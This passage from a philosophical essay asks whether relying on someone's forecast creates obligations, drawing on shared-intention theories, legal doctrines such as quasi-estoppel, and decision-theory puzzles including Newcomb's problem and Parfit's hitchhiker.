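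The duty does not depend on whether she relies on the outlook in any of these versions. Suppose she writes it down every morning because she likes to have it, but plants barley regardless. She has still willingly taken what her neighbours produce, and it would be odd if she could avoid contributing by ignoring it. Or suppose she copies the planting of the man next door without knowing that he follows the outlook. She depends on it as much as he does, because she will lose money if it is wrong, but she has not knowingly accepted anything from the people who produce it.

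Her reliance would usually be good evidence that she had accepted the benefit, since people don't often plan a year's planting around something they never wanted. But it wouldn't create the duty, and the duty would be to keep a gauge, not to plant barley. (The stranded hitchhiker in Derek Parfit's example, whom a driver rescues because he expects to be paid, has also accepted a benefit, though it is a further question whether it is rational for him to pay.)

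### Mutual reliance in a shared activity

In the ordinary subscription case, without any gauges, the forecaster might propose a trial to the grower. She would plant half her field with barley and half with beans, he would come every week to measure the soil moisture, and they would publish the results together. If she agreed but then ploughed up the barley in June because she was tired of the project, he would have a complaint that he would not have against a subscriber who had merely changed her mind.

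Alonso (2016), in *A Dual Aspect Theory of Shared Intention*, gives an explanation in which reliance is central. His topic is what makes people act together and not just side by side. Two strangers who walk down Fifth Avenue at the same pace without bumping into each other are not walking together, because they have no shared intention to do so. For Alonso a shared intention requires at least three things:

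- Each person intends that they do the thing together.
- Each relies on the other to intend this too, and to do his or her part when the time comes.
- These attitudes are common knowledge between them.

You can intend something, such as winning a lottery, only if you think your intention will settle whether it happens. The grower's intention doesn't settle by itself whether the trial takes place, because the forecaster has to intend it too. The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed that she can intend the joint activity if she reasonably believes that he intends it or will come to intend it. Alonso thinks this asks too much, and that she need only reasonably rely on him, which doesn't require belief. If the forecaster is indecisive and hasn't answered her yet, she could still reasonably rely on his taking part and order the seed.

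Once both openly have these attitudes, each affects what the other does. She signals that she will do her part by continuing to intend the trial where he can see it, and this strengthens his reliance on her. He turns down other work in June and buys a moisture probe. Alonso, adapting an argument of Scanlon's, holds that people have good reason to want protection from losses they would suffer by relying on assumptions we have induced or reinforced in them, and that this normally obliges us to prevent those losses. The grower can meet her obligation by doing her part, by warning him in time that she won't, or, if she does neither, by compensating him. If she had warned him in March, before he bought the probe, she might have owed him nothing more.

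But this duty comes from his reliance on her. Suppose that by May she has lost faith in his measurements and bought her own probe. She no longer relies on him, but he still drives out every week because she has let him think the trial is going ahead. She still owes him a warning before ploughing up the barley. Suppose instead that she relies on him as much as ever, but he has quietly arranged the same trial on another farm and would lose nothing if she dropped out. On Alonso's account, she seems to owe him nothing, because there is no loss for her to prevent.

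Her own reliance has an indirect role. If Alonso is right, she could not have intended the trial without relying on the forecaster, and she strengthened his reliance on her by openly intending it. That is about as close as any of these theories comes to letting reliance bind the person who relies. But her reliance only helped bring about the duty and is not the reason for it. If she had only pretended to intend the trial, without relying on him for anything, he would still have bought the probe and had at least as good a complaint.

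Bratman agrees that people who share an intention usually have obligations to each other, but he thinks these come from how they came to share it, such as through a promise, an assurance or induced reliance. People can also share an intention without any such history. In an example from Bratman (2008), two people meet by chance in the street, walk together briefly and part. They have arguably acted together, though neither owed it to the other to keep walking. Alonso replies that a basis for obligation is part of shared intention itself, because sharing an intention openly always reinforces the other person's reliance. He allows that special circumstances can stop the obligation from arising. Two people who plan to rob a bank together share an intention, but neither owes it to the other to open the safe. The dispute makes little practical difference for the grower. She agreed to the trial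 and the forecaster spent money on it, so Bratman too could say that she has an obligation to the forecaster.

### Joint commitment

On Margaret Gilbert's theory, the grower would be under a stronger obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts her standard example, in which Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, and Gilbert infers from this that he has an obligation to her. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, she requires any account of shared intention to explain such obligations. She explains Jack's by saying that he and Sue have a joint commitment, which neither can cancel alone. On her theory of promising, a promisor and promisee also have a joint commitment.

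According to Gilbert, these obligations exist whenever the joint commitment does. As Alonso describes her view, if I get you to dance with me by threatening to reveal your secret, you are still obliged to do your part, and so are the partners in a bank robbery. Gilbert answers the obvious objection by saying that the obligations are of a special, non-moral kind that comes from the jointness of the commitment. So on Gilbert's view the grower could not get out of the trial by giving notice, as she could on Alonso's. She would need the forecaster to agree, even if he had lost interest and stood to lose nothing, because the obligation does not depend on either party's reliance.

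Many philosophers find this too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people raiding a village together, where it seems wrong to say that one is entitled to hold the other to account for slacking. It also raises the question of whether joint commitment explains the obligations or merely redescribes them. Alonso similarly complains that Gilbert does not explain what about jointness obliges anyone.

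Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, keeps part of her idea. He agrees that Jack is committed to Sue in particular, but prefers not to call this an obligation. When Sue tells Jack to slow down, her criticism is part of their walking together. If a passer-by says the same thing, Jack could in principle tell him to mind his own business. The same seems true of the trial, where the forecaster can object to the ploughing as a partner in the project and a neighbour cannot. But it doesn't follow that the grower needs the forecaster's permission to stop. If she tells him early enough for him to find another field, and pays for anything he can't reuse, she does not seem to have wronged him.

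### Election and quasi-estoppel

One way the law holds people to a position is election, which applies when someone has to choose between two inconsistent rights. Once she has made her choice known, she can't switch to the other. Suppose the forecaster lets his clients pay either £300 in the spring or 2 per cent of what the crop sells for. His forecast leads the grower to expect a poor harvest, so she tells him she will pay the percentage. The crop sells for £40,000, and she owes him £800 even though she would now prefer to pay £300. Her choice binds her whatever her reason for it, so she would owe the same £800 if she had tossed a coin instead of relying on his forecast.

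JD Supra's *Equitable Estoppel*, a note on Texas law, lists election, ratification, acquiescence and acceptance of benefits as forms of quasi-estoppel. This doctrine stops a party from asserting, to someone else's disadvantage, a right that is inconsistent with a position it took earlier. It applies when it would be unconscionable to let the party change its position after acquiescing in the old one or accepting a benefit from it. Unlike ordinary equitable estoppel, it does not require the other side to show a false representation or detrimental reliance.

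Under the Idaho Court of Appeals' slightly different statement of the conditions (1986), the party must have gained some advantage, caused the other side some disadvantage, or induced it to change its position, and the inconsistency must be unconscionable. So the other side's reliance can help establish quasi-estoppel, but it isn't essential. In *Willard v. Ward*, an Oklahoma court applied the unconscionability test to a man who had left an earlier case to his lawyer, a fact that did not settle the matter by itself. By analogy, the grower could not escape her choice of fee merely by saying that she had left the decision to the forecaster.

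*Beltzer v. United States* comes unusually close to the question of whether a relying party can be bound. A man inherited shares from his father. He signed an estate tax return that valued his portion at $59,713.41, and so benefited from a lower estate tax. Later he claimed that the shares had been worth $118,019.64, since a higher starting value would reduce his tax on any gain when he sold them. The court described his reliance on the lower figure as unwitting. It also thought it quite natural for the government to invoke quasi-estoppel and a "duty of consistency" against him. The government's argument did not depend on his having trusted the valuation, which would have lowered his tax even if he had privately thought it absurd.

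Courts also consider whether the party had a choice about taking the benefit, much as Simmons does. According to a summary of *Hicks v. Combs*, someone who accepts and keeps the benefits of a transaction that he "was not required to take" may not then question its validity. It is less clear whether anyone else must have acted on his acceptance. *Estate Burrough Cennamo v. American Security & Trust Company* concerned a person who challenges a will after acquiescing in it. The trial court read an older decision to mean that a change of position by others would support an estoppel but was not necessary for one. The appeals court observed that the trial court had overlooked later passages in that decision.

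These doctrines limit what a party can later argue, which is narrower than obliging it to carry on. *Blowing Hot and Cold on the Frozen Tundra* says that under Alaska's version, which the state's supreme court applied to a dairy farmer, a party that has gained from asserting a position must accept the burden of that position in later proceedings. A court might therefore refuse to let the grower argue that she had chosen the £300, but it would not require her to keep using the outlook or to plant barley next spring.

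### The duty to limit losses

Another legal rule, which lawyers often call the duty to mitigate, seems to impose a duty on the relying agent directly. A person harmed by someone else's breach of contract cannot recover damages for losses she could reasonably have avoided.

Suppose the grower pays the forecaster to ring her before a frost, and he forgets. She wakes at two in the morning and finds that the frost has already killed beans worth £600. She could save the rest, worth £1,200, by covering them at once, but she goes back to bed, reasoning that he should have rung and can pay for all the beans. She can claim the £600 from him but not the £1,200.

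"Duty" is a misleading word for this rule. The forecaster can't sue her for staying in bed, and she doesn't wrong him by losing her own beans. He just isn't liable for the loss she could have prevented by getting up. The rule therefore gives her a strong reason to get up but creates no obligation, as the term is used here. It also counts against the idea that she must keep relying on him. She could reasonably count on his call before two o'clock, but once she has seen the frost, she can no longer leave the matter to him and hold him liable for the result.

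### Chains of reliance

The grower is most likely to take on a serious duty when she leads someone else to rely on the same prediction. For example, if a maltster needs barley in September and the outlook is for a dry summer, what she tells him could put her under an obligation to him.

If she says nothing, he may still guess that she will plant barley, because she usually follows the outlook, and turn another supplier away. If she then plants beans, he will be short of barley, but he will have no more reason to complain than the people who set their clocks by Kant's daily walk would have had if he skipped it.

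If she tells him that she means to plant barley, he has better grounds for counting on it. If she then changes her mind, she may owe it to him to say so, but she doesn't yet owe him any barley. Similarly, Gazza may owe it to his barman friend to mention that he is taking the job after all.

If she promises him twenty tonnes, she is obliged to supply them. The forecast, her confidence in it and her plans for the field can be the same whether or not she promises, so none of them explains the obligation. Theorists of promising explain it in different ways, but none needs to mention her reliance on the forecaster, because she would owe the same twenty tonnes if she had made the promise on a hunch.

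Her reliance doesn't excuse her either. If the summer is wet and she harvests only twelve tonnes, she still owes the maltster eight more. She must buy them elsewhere or compensate him for his loss, unless she promised the barley only on condition that the summer was dry. If the forecaster was careless, she may be able to recover some of the cost from him, as Mardon did from Esso. That would be a separate claim, and the maltster would not have to wait for her to win it.

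If the grower breaks a promise, she must answer to the person she made it to. *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* compares promising you that I will take you to the shop with promising your sister that I will take you. I have to do the same thing in both cases, but if I don't, I wrong you in the first and your sister in the second. So if the grower promises the forecaster, who is the maltster's brother-in-law, that she will deliver twenty tonnes to the maltster, the forecaster is the one she wrongs if she doesn't deliver. He has this claim because he received the promise, and he would have it even if he had never made a forecast.

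Longer chains work in the same way. The grower relies on the forecaster, the maltster relies on the grower, and a brewer may rely on the maltster's promise of malt. Each of them may owe something to the next person along. Relying on the outlook gave the grower a reason to promise barley, but it did not itself put her under a duty. Her duty is to the maltster, who relies on her, and not to the forecaster.

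The forecaster can also rely on the grower, as when he stocks barley seed because he expects the grower to follow his advice. Black (2018), in *Reliance and its Obligations*, proposes a principle about when reliance creates a moral obligation. Its conditions include that someone intentionally caused the reliance, that harm follows, and that the parties are not adversaries in certain ways. Another condition concerns what people know.

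If the grower has never mentioned seed to him, she has not intentionally caused him to buy any, and he takes the risk of his own prediction. She also wouldn't owe him much if they were haggling over the price and each was bluffing about their plans. But suppose she tells him, "I always plant what you recommend, so get the seed in," knowing that he will have to pay for it and can't sell it to anyone else. Then she probably owes him something, and Alonso's three options seem about right. If she changes her mind before he places the order, she can tell him. If he has already paid for the seed, she will have to buy it or cover his loss.

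## Must you act as a predictor expected once it has acted on its forecast?

If the grower never asked the forecaster for barley seed, and he stocked it only because he predicted she would order some, she owes him nothing. But it might still be irrational for her to buy elsewhere. Suppose that in February he tests soil for free for farmers he expects to order from him in April, and he is very good at predicting who will. He tests hers. By April she has the results, she has promised him nothing, and another merchant sells the seed for £40 less. Does she have any reason to do what he predicted?

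Decision theorists have argued about questions like this for half a century, mostly using two invented cases, Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker. They ask what an agent ought to choose if she wants the best result for herself, rather than what people actually choose, which is a question for experiments.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor put the million in box B if he predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. He has been right 99 per cent of the time, and he has already gone. He acted on his forecast but did not rely on it, in the sense used so far, because he loses nothing if it is wrong.

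Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use the problem to compare three theories of rational choice, one of which is their own. *Causal decision theory* tells the chooser to do whatever would cause the best results. She imagines taking one box and then imagines taking both, and each time she holds fixed whatever her act cannot affect, including what is already in box B. If q is the chance that box B is full, she expects:

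- from box B alone: q × 1,000,000
- from both boxes: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so she takes both. The predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and left box B empty.

*Evidential decision theory* tells her to do whatever she would be happiest to learn that she had done. It treats her act as evidence about what is in the box:

- box B alone: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
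- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So she takes only box B and probably goes home rich.

Under *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, she asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. They treat that procedure as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and desires and returns an action. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world add 6,288 and 1,048, both will show 7,336, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a competent predictor has worked out what her function returns. When she imagines taking both boxes, she should therefore also imagine that he expected it. This gives her the same figures of 990,000 and 11,000, so she takes only box B.

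The differences are easier to see in symbols. Let a be an act, x what the agent has observed, and V the value of the outcome. Each theory picks the act with the highest expected value, E, but they calculate it differently:

- **Evidential:** E(V | x, a), the expected value given that she has observed x and does a.
- **Causal:** E(V | x, do(a)), where "do(a)" means that she changes her act and its effects in imagination and leaves everything else as it is.
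- **Functional:** E(V | do(F(x) = a)), where F is her decision function. In imagination she changes what F returns when she observes x, and with it everything that depends on this, such as an accurate prediction.

Unlike the functional formula, the causal and evidential formulas treat what the agent has observed as settled. This difference matters little in Newcomb's problem but a great deal in Parfit's hitchhiker problem.

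### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver nearby a great reward if she takes him home, payable when they get there. But he is transparent, so a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. He is also never self-denying, meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home, and so that he won't pay. He therefore cannot convincingly promise to pay, and she has no reason to take him.

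In the version that decision theorists now discuss, set out by Yudkowsky and Soares, being left to die is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town. She cannot make him pay once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy.

The driver and the hitchhiker rely on each other. She relies on her forecast that he will pay, and if he doesn't, she has gone out of her way for nothing. He relies on her to get him to town. He also has to predict his own conduct before he can honestly say that he will pay. Academian and Heighn, in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, point out that while he is talking to the driver he already has a model of how he will decide in town. She reads that model's prediction in his face.

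Now suppose she has driven him to town, and he is standing at the cash machine. A causal decision theorist does not pay, because paying costs $1,000 and cannot bring about a rescue that has already happened. He could have worked this out in the desert, so he could not honestly have said he would pay, and the driver would probably have left him there.

An evidential decision theorist keeps his money at the cash machine, even though he takes only one box in Newcomb's problem and people who pay are nearly always rescued. He has to take account of everything he knows, and he already knows that he is in town, so paying would give him no further evidence that he was rescued. Learning that he was going to pay would have been wonderful news in the desert, but now it would mean only that he is about to be $1,000 poorer. He too could have foreseen that he would not pay, and he probably dies in the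 desert as well.

An evidential agent rescued from the desert refuses to pay because he already knows he is safe when he chooses. Suppose instead that he had fainted and half woken with a bandage over his eyes, unable to tell whether he was in a hospital or still in the desert. If he had to decide then whether to authorise a payment that would go through only if he was safe, he would authorise it, because doing so would be excellent evidence that he was safe. If he first took the bandage off and saw a nurse, he would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold.

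A functional decision theorist pays. He asks what would follow if his decision function, given the observation that he is in town, returned "don't pay". The driver's forecast depends on that output, so he imagines that she would probably have left him. If we count being left as 0 and being rescued as 1,000,000, he compares:

- paying: 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010
- not paying: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

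He thinks that if he were going to refuse, the driver would very likely have known it. He doesn't think that getting money from the machine now causes the car to have stopped earlier.

To many people this looks like a mistake, because he can see that he is safe and yet relies on a calculation in which he probably isn't. Nate Soares replies that when he stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert, because that is how he evaluates counterfactuals. He denies that he pays because of a commitment. He thinks he needs none, since the same reasoning gives the same answer wherever and whenever he runs it. The 2017 paper is slightly more open to talk of commitment. It says that functional agents act as they would ideally have precommitted to act, though it bases the case for the theory on how well they do.

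If Soares is right, rationality requires the hitchhiker to pay even though nothing settled his choice in advance. But the theory needs an account of what would be true if his decision function returned an output other than its actual one, which is a bit like asking what else would be different if 6,288 and 1,048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory general account, and say that working out which things depend on a decision function in this way is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. In the puzzle, the driver's forecast depends by stipulation on what the hitchhiker will do. With a real driver, someone would have to work out how far her forecast depended on his decision procedure and how far on other things, such as his complexion.

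### When it is worth being disposed to pay

We can set aside what he should do at the cash machine and ask whether, in the desert, he is better off being the sort of person who will pay. The rival theorists can largely agree about this. Let B be the value of being rescued and c the cost of paying. Let r1 be the chance that the driver rescues someone who is disposed to pay, and r0 the chance that she rescues someone who is not. Only those she rescues ever have to decide about paying, so their expected values are:

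- disposed to pay: r1 × (B − c)
- not disposed to pay: r0 × B

The disposition is worth having if r1(B − c) > r0B. Subtracting r0B from both sides and adding r1c gives (r1 − r0)B > r1c. Dividing by r1B, we get:

(r1 − r0)/r1 > c/B

The left side is the fraction of a payer's chance of rescue that comes from his being a payer, and the right side is the price divided by the benefit.

Suppose the driver judges payers and non-payers with the same accuracy, p. Then r1 = p and r0 = 1 − p, so the condition becomes (2p − 1)/p > c/B. With B = $1,000,000 and c = $1,000, the right side is 0.001, and p must be above about 0.50025. A driver who is barely better than a coin toss is good enough. If she charged $500,000, she would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time, and if she charged $900,000, about 91 per cent of the time. (In Newcomb's problem the corresponding figure is 0.5005. It is slightly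 higher because someone who takes only box B gives up the $1,000 even when the predictor has left box B empty.)

The calculation assumes that p is her accuracy about each kind of person separately. Suppose that 99 out of 100 stranded travellers pay, and a driver who has noticed this picks up everybody. She is right 99 per cent of the time, like the driver in the puzzle. But r1 and r0 are both 1, so the left side of the condition is zero, and being disposed to pay is not worth even a dollar. The same is true if she judges him by his shoes, or if his face is so innocent that she would have believed him whatever he meant to do. If his disposition makes no difference to the forecast, the forecast gives him no reason to pay, even if it is usually right and the driver staked a lot on it.

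A forecast can also depend on what someone will do without giving her a reason to do it, if the benefit does not depend on the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who is an excellent and honest predictor. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She gets a letter from the blackmailer, who has found out whether the rumour is true. He sends the letter if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 when she gets it, or there are termites and she won't pay.

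An evidential decision theorist pays, because given the letter, paying proves she has no termites. But if the chance of termites is t and the blackmailer never makes a mistake, someone disposed to pay can expect to lose t × 1,000,000 + (1 − t) × 1,000, while someone disposed to refuse can expect to lose only t × 1,000,000. Her disposition affects when she receives the letter, but not whether she has termites. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse.

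Suppose the soil test is worth £300 to the grower and ordering from the forecaster costs her an extra £40, so c/B is about 0.13. If he tests the soil of 80 per cent of the farmers who are disposed to order and 60 per cent of those who are not, the left side of the condition is 0.25. That is more than 0.13, so the disposition is worth having. If he instead tests the soil of 75 per cent of the second group, the left side falls to about 0.06 and the disposition is no longer worth having. The same condition would apply if people gave something in advance to an AI system because they forecast that it would later keep its side of a deal.

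### Does a good disposition make the act rational?

The condition determines what sort of person it is best to be in the desert, but not what that person should do in town. David Gauthier thought that the answer to the first question settles the second. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasted straightforward maximisers, who always do what is best for themselves, with constrained maximisers, who keep mutually advantageous agreements with people they expect to do the same, even when cheating would benefit them more. Gauthier supposed that people are translucent, meaning that others can often, though not always, tell what they are like. Others will therefore tend to leave straightforward maximisers out of agreements, so constrained maximisers will do better. He concluded that it is rational both to be a constrained maximiser and to act like one. Translucency plays the same role in his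 argument as the driver's skill at detecting lies.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but denies that this makes it rational to act on it. In his main example, you and Parfit are on a desert island, and you plan to make him your slave by threatening to set off a bomb. He therefore makes himself someone who ignores threats, and since you can see that he has, he expects you not to threaten him. But in a momentary lapse you threaten to blow you both up unless he gives you a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, he should refuse, even though he will die.

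Gauthier once accepted that. He later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit replies that his habit of ignoring threats may have saved his life last year. If so, acquiring it made his life go better, and Gauthier's view still implies that he should die for a coconut. Parfit thinks Gauthier should instead say that it is rational to act on a disposition only if having it is good for one at the time. That avoids the coconut result, but it also gives up the promises Gauthier wanted to defend, because if someone can break a promise quickly and in secret, being trustworthy no longer benefits him by the time he comes to keep it.

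These principles have different implications for the hitchhiker. His disposition to pay saved his life and costs him $1,000, so on Gauthier's revised view it is rational for him to pay. If the test is whether the disposition is good for him now, he should drop it when he reaches the cash machine, unless perhaps he will need a lift back with the same driver.

Parfit's 1984 book uses a case from Thomas Schelling that poses a harder problem for the general idea that good dispositions make the resulting acts rational. An armed robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber leaves. It was rational to take the drug, and it would be irrational to take an antidote while the robber is in the house, but what the man does under the drug's influence is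 still irrational. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. In the later paper, he adds that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the man's mad acts have no good effects. If the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, it is very hard to believe that he acts rationally just because he was wise to take the drug.

That seems to me decisive

A critic of Gauthier might object that an act can be irrational even if it comes from a useful disposition, and this probably succeeds against his general principle. The objection is weaker against functional decision theory, which does not say that every act from a useful disposition is rational. The robber left because of the drug, and nothing good depended on a decision to burn the manuscripts. The coconut case is harder for the theory. If you usually make threats only when you predict that they will work,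 a functional decision theorist may have to refuse to give in even when refusing gets him killed.

### The toxin puzzle and resolute choice

Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle raises a similar question about intentions. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He has a machine that reliably detects intentions, and if it detects that you intend to drink, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink. Kavka concluded that we can't form intentions just because we would benefit from having them. We also need reasons to do what we intend.

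The machine responds to what you intend at midnight, but the driver in Parfit's case has to be right about what the hitchhiker will do. If she could detect only present sincerity, a hitchhiker who meant to pay but changed his mind in town would get the lift without paying. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that their agents are clever enough to know in the desert what they will do in town.

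On Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, set out in a 1990 book, you can rationally intend to drink the toxin and then rationally drink it. He contrasts resolute choosers with sophisticated ones, who predict what they will want later and consider only plans they will then be willing to carry out. A sophisticated chooser therefore never forms the intention and never gets the million. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best as a whole and carries it out because she adopted it, so she gets the million and is briefly ill.

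Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, explains that committing oneself to an option can look impossible for a rational agent, because it seems redundant if one prefers the option anyway and irrational if one doesn't. She describes resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when one believes it conflicts with one's present preferences. If a rational agent can be resolute, she suggests, then paying to remove one's other options may be a needlessly roundabout way of getting the same benefits.

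A resolute hitchhiker would plan in the desert to accept the lift and pay, and would then pay. Soares would also pay, but for a different reason. Suppose the driver finds the hitchhiker unconscious, reads his diary, concludes that he would pay, and takes him to town. He has made no plan to stick to, so resoluteness gives him no reason to pay. Soares's reasoning still applies if the driver's forecast depended on what he would decide.

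Unlike McClennen, Michael Bratman argued in a 1998 essay that it is not rational to drink the toxin, even though he thinks that plans should resist reconsideration. An agent has to choose among the things now in her control, and she can no longer affect whether she gets the million. Bratman suggested asking whether she would be glad afterwards that she had stuck to her plan. Someone who stuck to a plan to stop at one glass of wine will probably be glad the next morning, but someone who drank the toxin will wish that she hadn't. By that test the hitchhiker shouldn't pay either, because he would have been just as glad of the rescue if he had kept the $1,000.

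Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, defends plans more strongly. His Ulysses is an office worker who decides to go straight home to Penelope, although he expects to prefer a drink with his friends when he passes their bar, the Sirens. Verbeek thinks this decision can make it rational for him to walk past. People make plans partly because they have little time to think and make mistakes at the last minute, and Ulysses has reason to distrust what he will think outside the bar. Plans would not help with this if people reopened them whenever they liked, so he should not reconsider without new information.

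It isn't obvious what this implies for the hitchhiker. He has learned nothing in town that he did not expect, which suggests he should stick to his plan. But if either of his judgments deserves distrust, it is surely the one he made while dying of thirst. At the cash machine he is safe, has plenty of time, and knows what paying will cost him. Verbeek's reasons for honouring an earlier decision fit Ulysses much better than they fit him.

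Another objection is that a decision can't create a reason at all. If deciding to pay gave the hitchhiker a reason to pay, it seems that people could make any foolish act reasonable just by deciding on it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Verbeek replies that it sometimes happens and is harmless. Suppose a mother with one treat and two equally deserving children decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Jane if it lands tails. When it does, fairness gives her a reason to choose Jane that she would not have had without her decision. That may be right, but her reason depends on fairness to her children, and a hitchhiker who cares only about himself has no reason of that kind.

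### The Binding Principle

If the hitchhiker could have signed an irrevocable order to his bank while in the desert, he would have done so and been saved, even if he were a causal decision theorist. Some philosophers therefore think that he dies because he has no way to bind himself, and that causal decision theory is not at fault.

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the assumption behind this defence the Binding Principle. Under this principle, counterintuitive results do not count against a decision theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He finds it in a paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who apply it to a story about Eve. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to her faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each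 piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking any given piece leaves her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up 9 worse off than if she had refused them all. She would be fine if she could bind herself to stop after some large finite number.

Meacham objects that the agent might be all right if she could bind herself, but that would be a different situation from the one she is in. He compares her to a man who must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, knowing that Death has predicted where he will go and will be waiting there. The man would have an even chance of surviving if he had a coin whose fall Death could not foresee, but this does not tell him what to do without one.

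He allows that a theory is not at fault if no decision rule could avoid the bad result without binding, but some rules can. One is his *committal decision theory*, which ranks complete strategies, covering every decision the agent might face, by their expected value given her initial beliefs and aims. She should do whatever the best strategy prescribes now. The hitchhiker should pay under this rule, which doesn't require him to have willpower or a prior commitment.

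Committal decision theory gives some bad advice of its own. In Meacham's example, an alcoholic enjoys the company at her local bar but believes that she will probably drink if she goes. The theory still tells her to go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. Meacham therefore concludes only that the standard theories' bad results for agents who cannot bind themselves count against those theories, which might still be the best overall.

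### The causal theorist's reply

Causal decision theorists know that people who take one box tend to go home richer, and that people who would pay tend to survive. They usually reply that this is no evidence about which choice is rational. Allan Gibbard and William Harper write that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded." On this view, the hitchhiker in the desert has every reason to become someone who will pay, if he can, but once he is in town he has no reason to pay. If he can't change himself, he is unlucky, much as a man without red hair would be if the driver rescued only people with red hair.

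Meacham finds this reply consistent but not very satisfying, because it merely repeats the causal theory's own verdict about which acts are rational. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the comparison with arbitrary rewards is unfair. A predictor who rewarded people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet would be rewarding a particular way of deciding, and nobody would conclude that people should decide that way. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, gives the million to anyone who will predictably take one box, however they decide.

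Evidential decision theorists also take a risk when they defend their theory by pointing to the wealth of those who follow it. Meacham describes an example of Arntzenius's in which the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A causal decision theorist ignores the forecast, since it doesn't affect the game. She backs the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 ahead. An evidential decision theorist reasons that, whether she is going to win or lose, she will do better by betting on the Red Sox. She backs them every time and can expect to finish $7 down, even though every forecast she relies on is true.

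So neither side can settle the matter by comparing payoffs. They disagree about what the hitchhiker should hold fixed when he imagines refusing to pay. The causal theorist holds fixed that the hitchhiker is already in town, and Soares does not. Holding it fixed is the more natural way to think at a cash machine. But the causal theorist must then advise the hitchhiker in the desert to become someone who will later pay, even though the causal theorist considers paying a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that causal decision theory is not the correct theory of rational choice. Some of its defenders, including James Joyce, accept the consequence and say that it can be rational to plan one thing and later do another.

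### What the hitchhiker owes the driver

None of this shows whether the hitchhiker owes the driver $1,000. In Parfit's version he probably does, because he promised to pay her and she drove him home. If he keeps the money, she can complain that he broke his word, and he can't answer her by saying that keeping it was rational under causal decision theory. Any of the theories of promising would explain her complaint better than a theory of rational choice.

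He can also owe her the money when her forecast gives him no reason to pay. Suppose he promises $1,000 to a driver who picks up everybody. She would have rescued him anyway, so being disposed to pay didn't benefit him, and even a functional decision theorist who cares only about himself would keep the money. But she is entitled to it because he promised it to her.

The hitchhiker can also have a reason to pay when he owes nothing. Suppose the driver read his diary but never mentioned money, and he woke up in town without having agreed to anything. He should be grateful to her, but she relied on her prediction at her own risk. According to functional decision theory, he should still find a cash machine and pay her. Newcomb's problem is a purer example. Someone who takes only box B may be rational to leave the $1,000 behind, but she doesn't owe that to the predictor and wouldn't wrong him by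 taking the money.

People may find it easier to accept that the hitchhiker should pay because they are thinking about what he owes. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that paying the driver has exactly the same structure as leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent and full. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. One explanation Yudkowsky and Soares offer is that the hitchhiker's case has moral overtones, since he would be betraying someone who saved his life. If he would rather lose $1,000 than break his word, there is no puzzle. He then prefers to pay when he reaches the cash machine, paying is rational according to all three theories, and he can honestly promise in the desert that he will pay.

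The grower has had her free soil test, and the other merchant is still £40 cheaper. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, she should save the £40. Under functional decision theory, she should order from the forecaster, provided that he can tell which farmers will order and gives the test to enough of those who will and few enough of those who won't. Even then, buying from the other merchant would be a mistake, if Soares is right, but it would not wrong the forecaster.

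## Do people treat predictions and reliance as binding?

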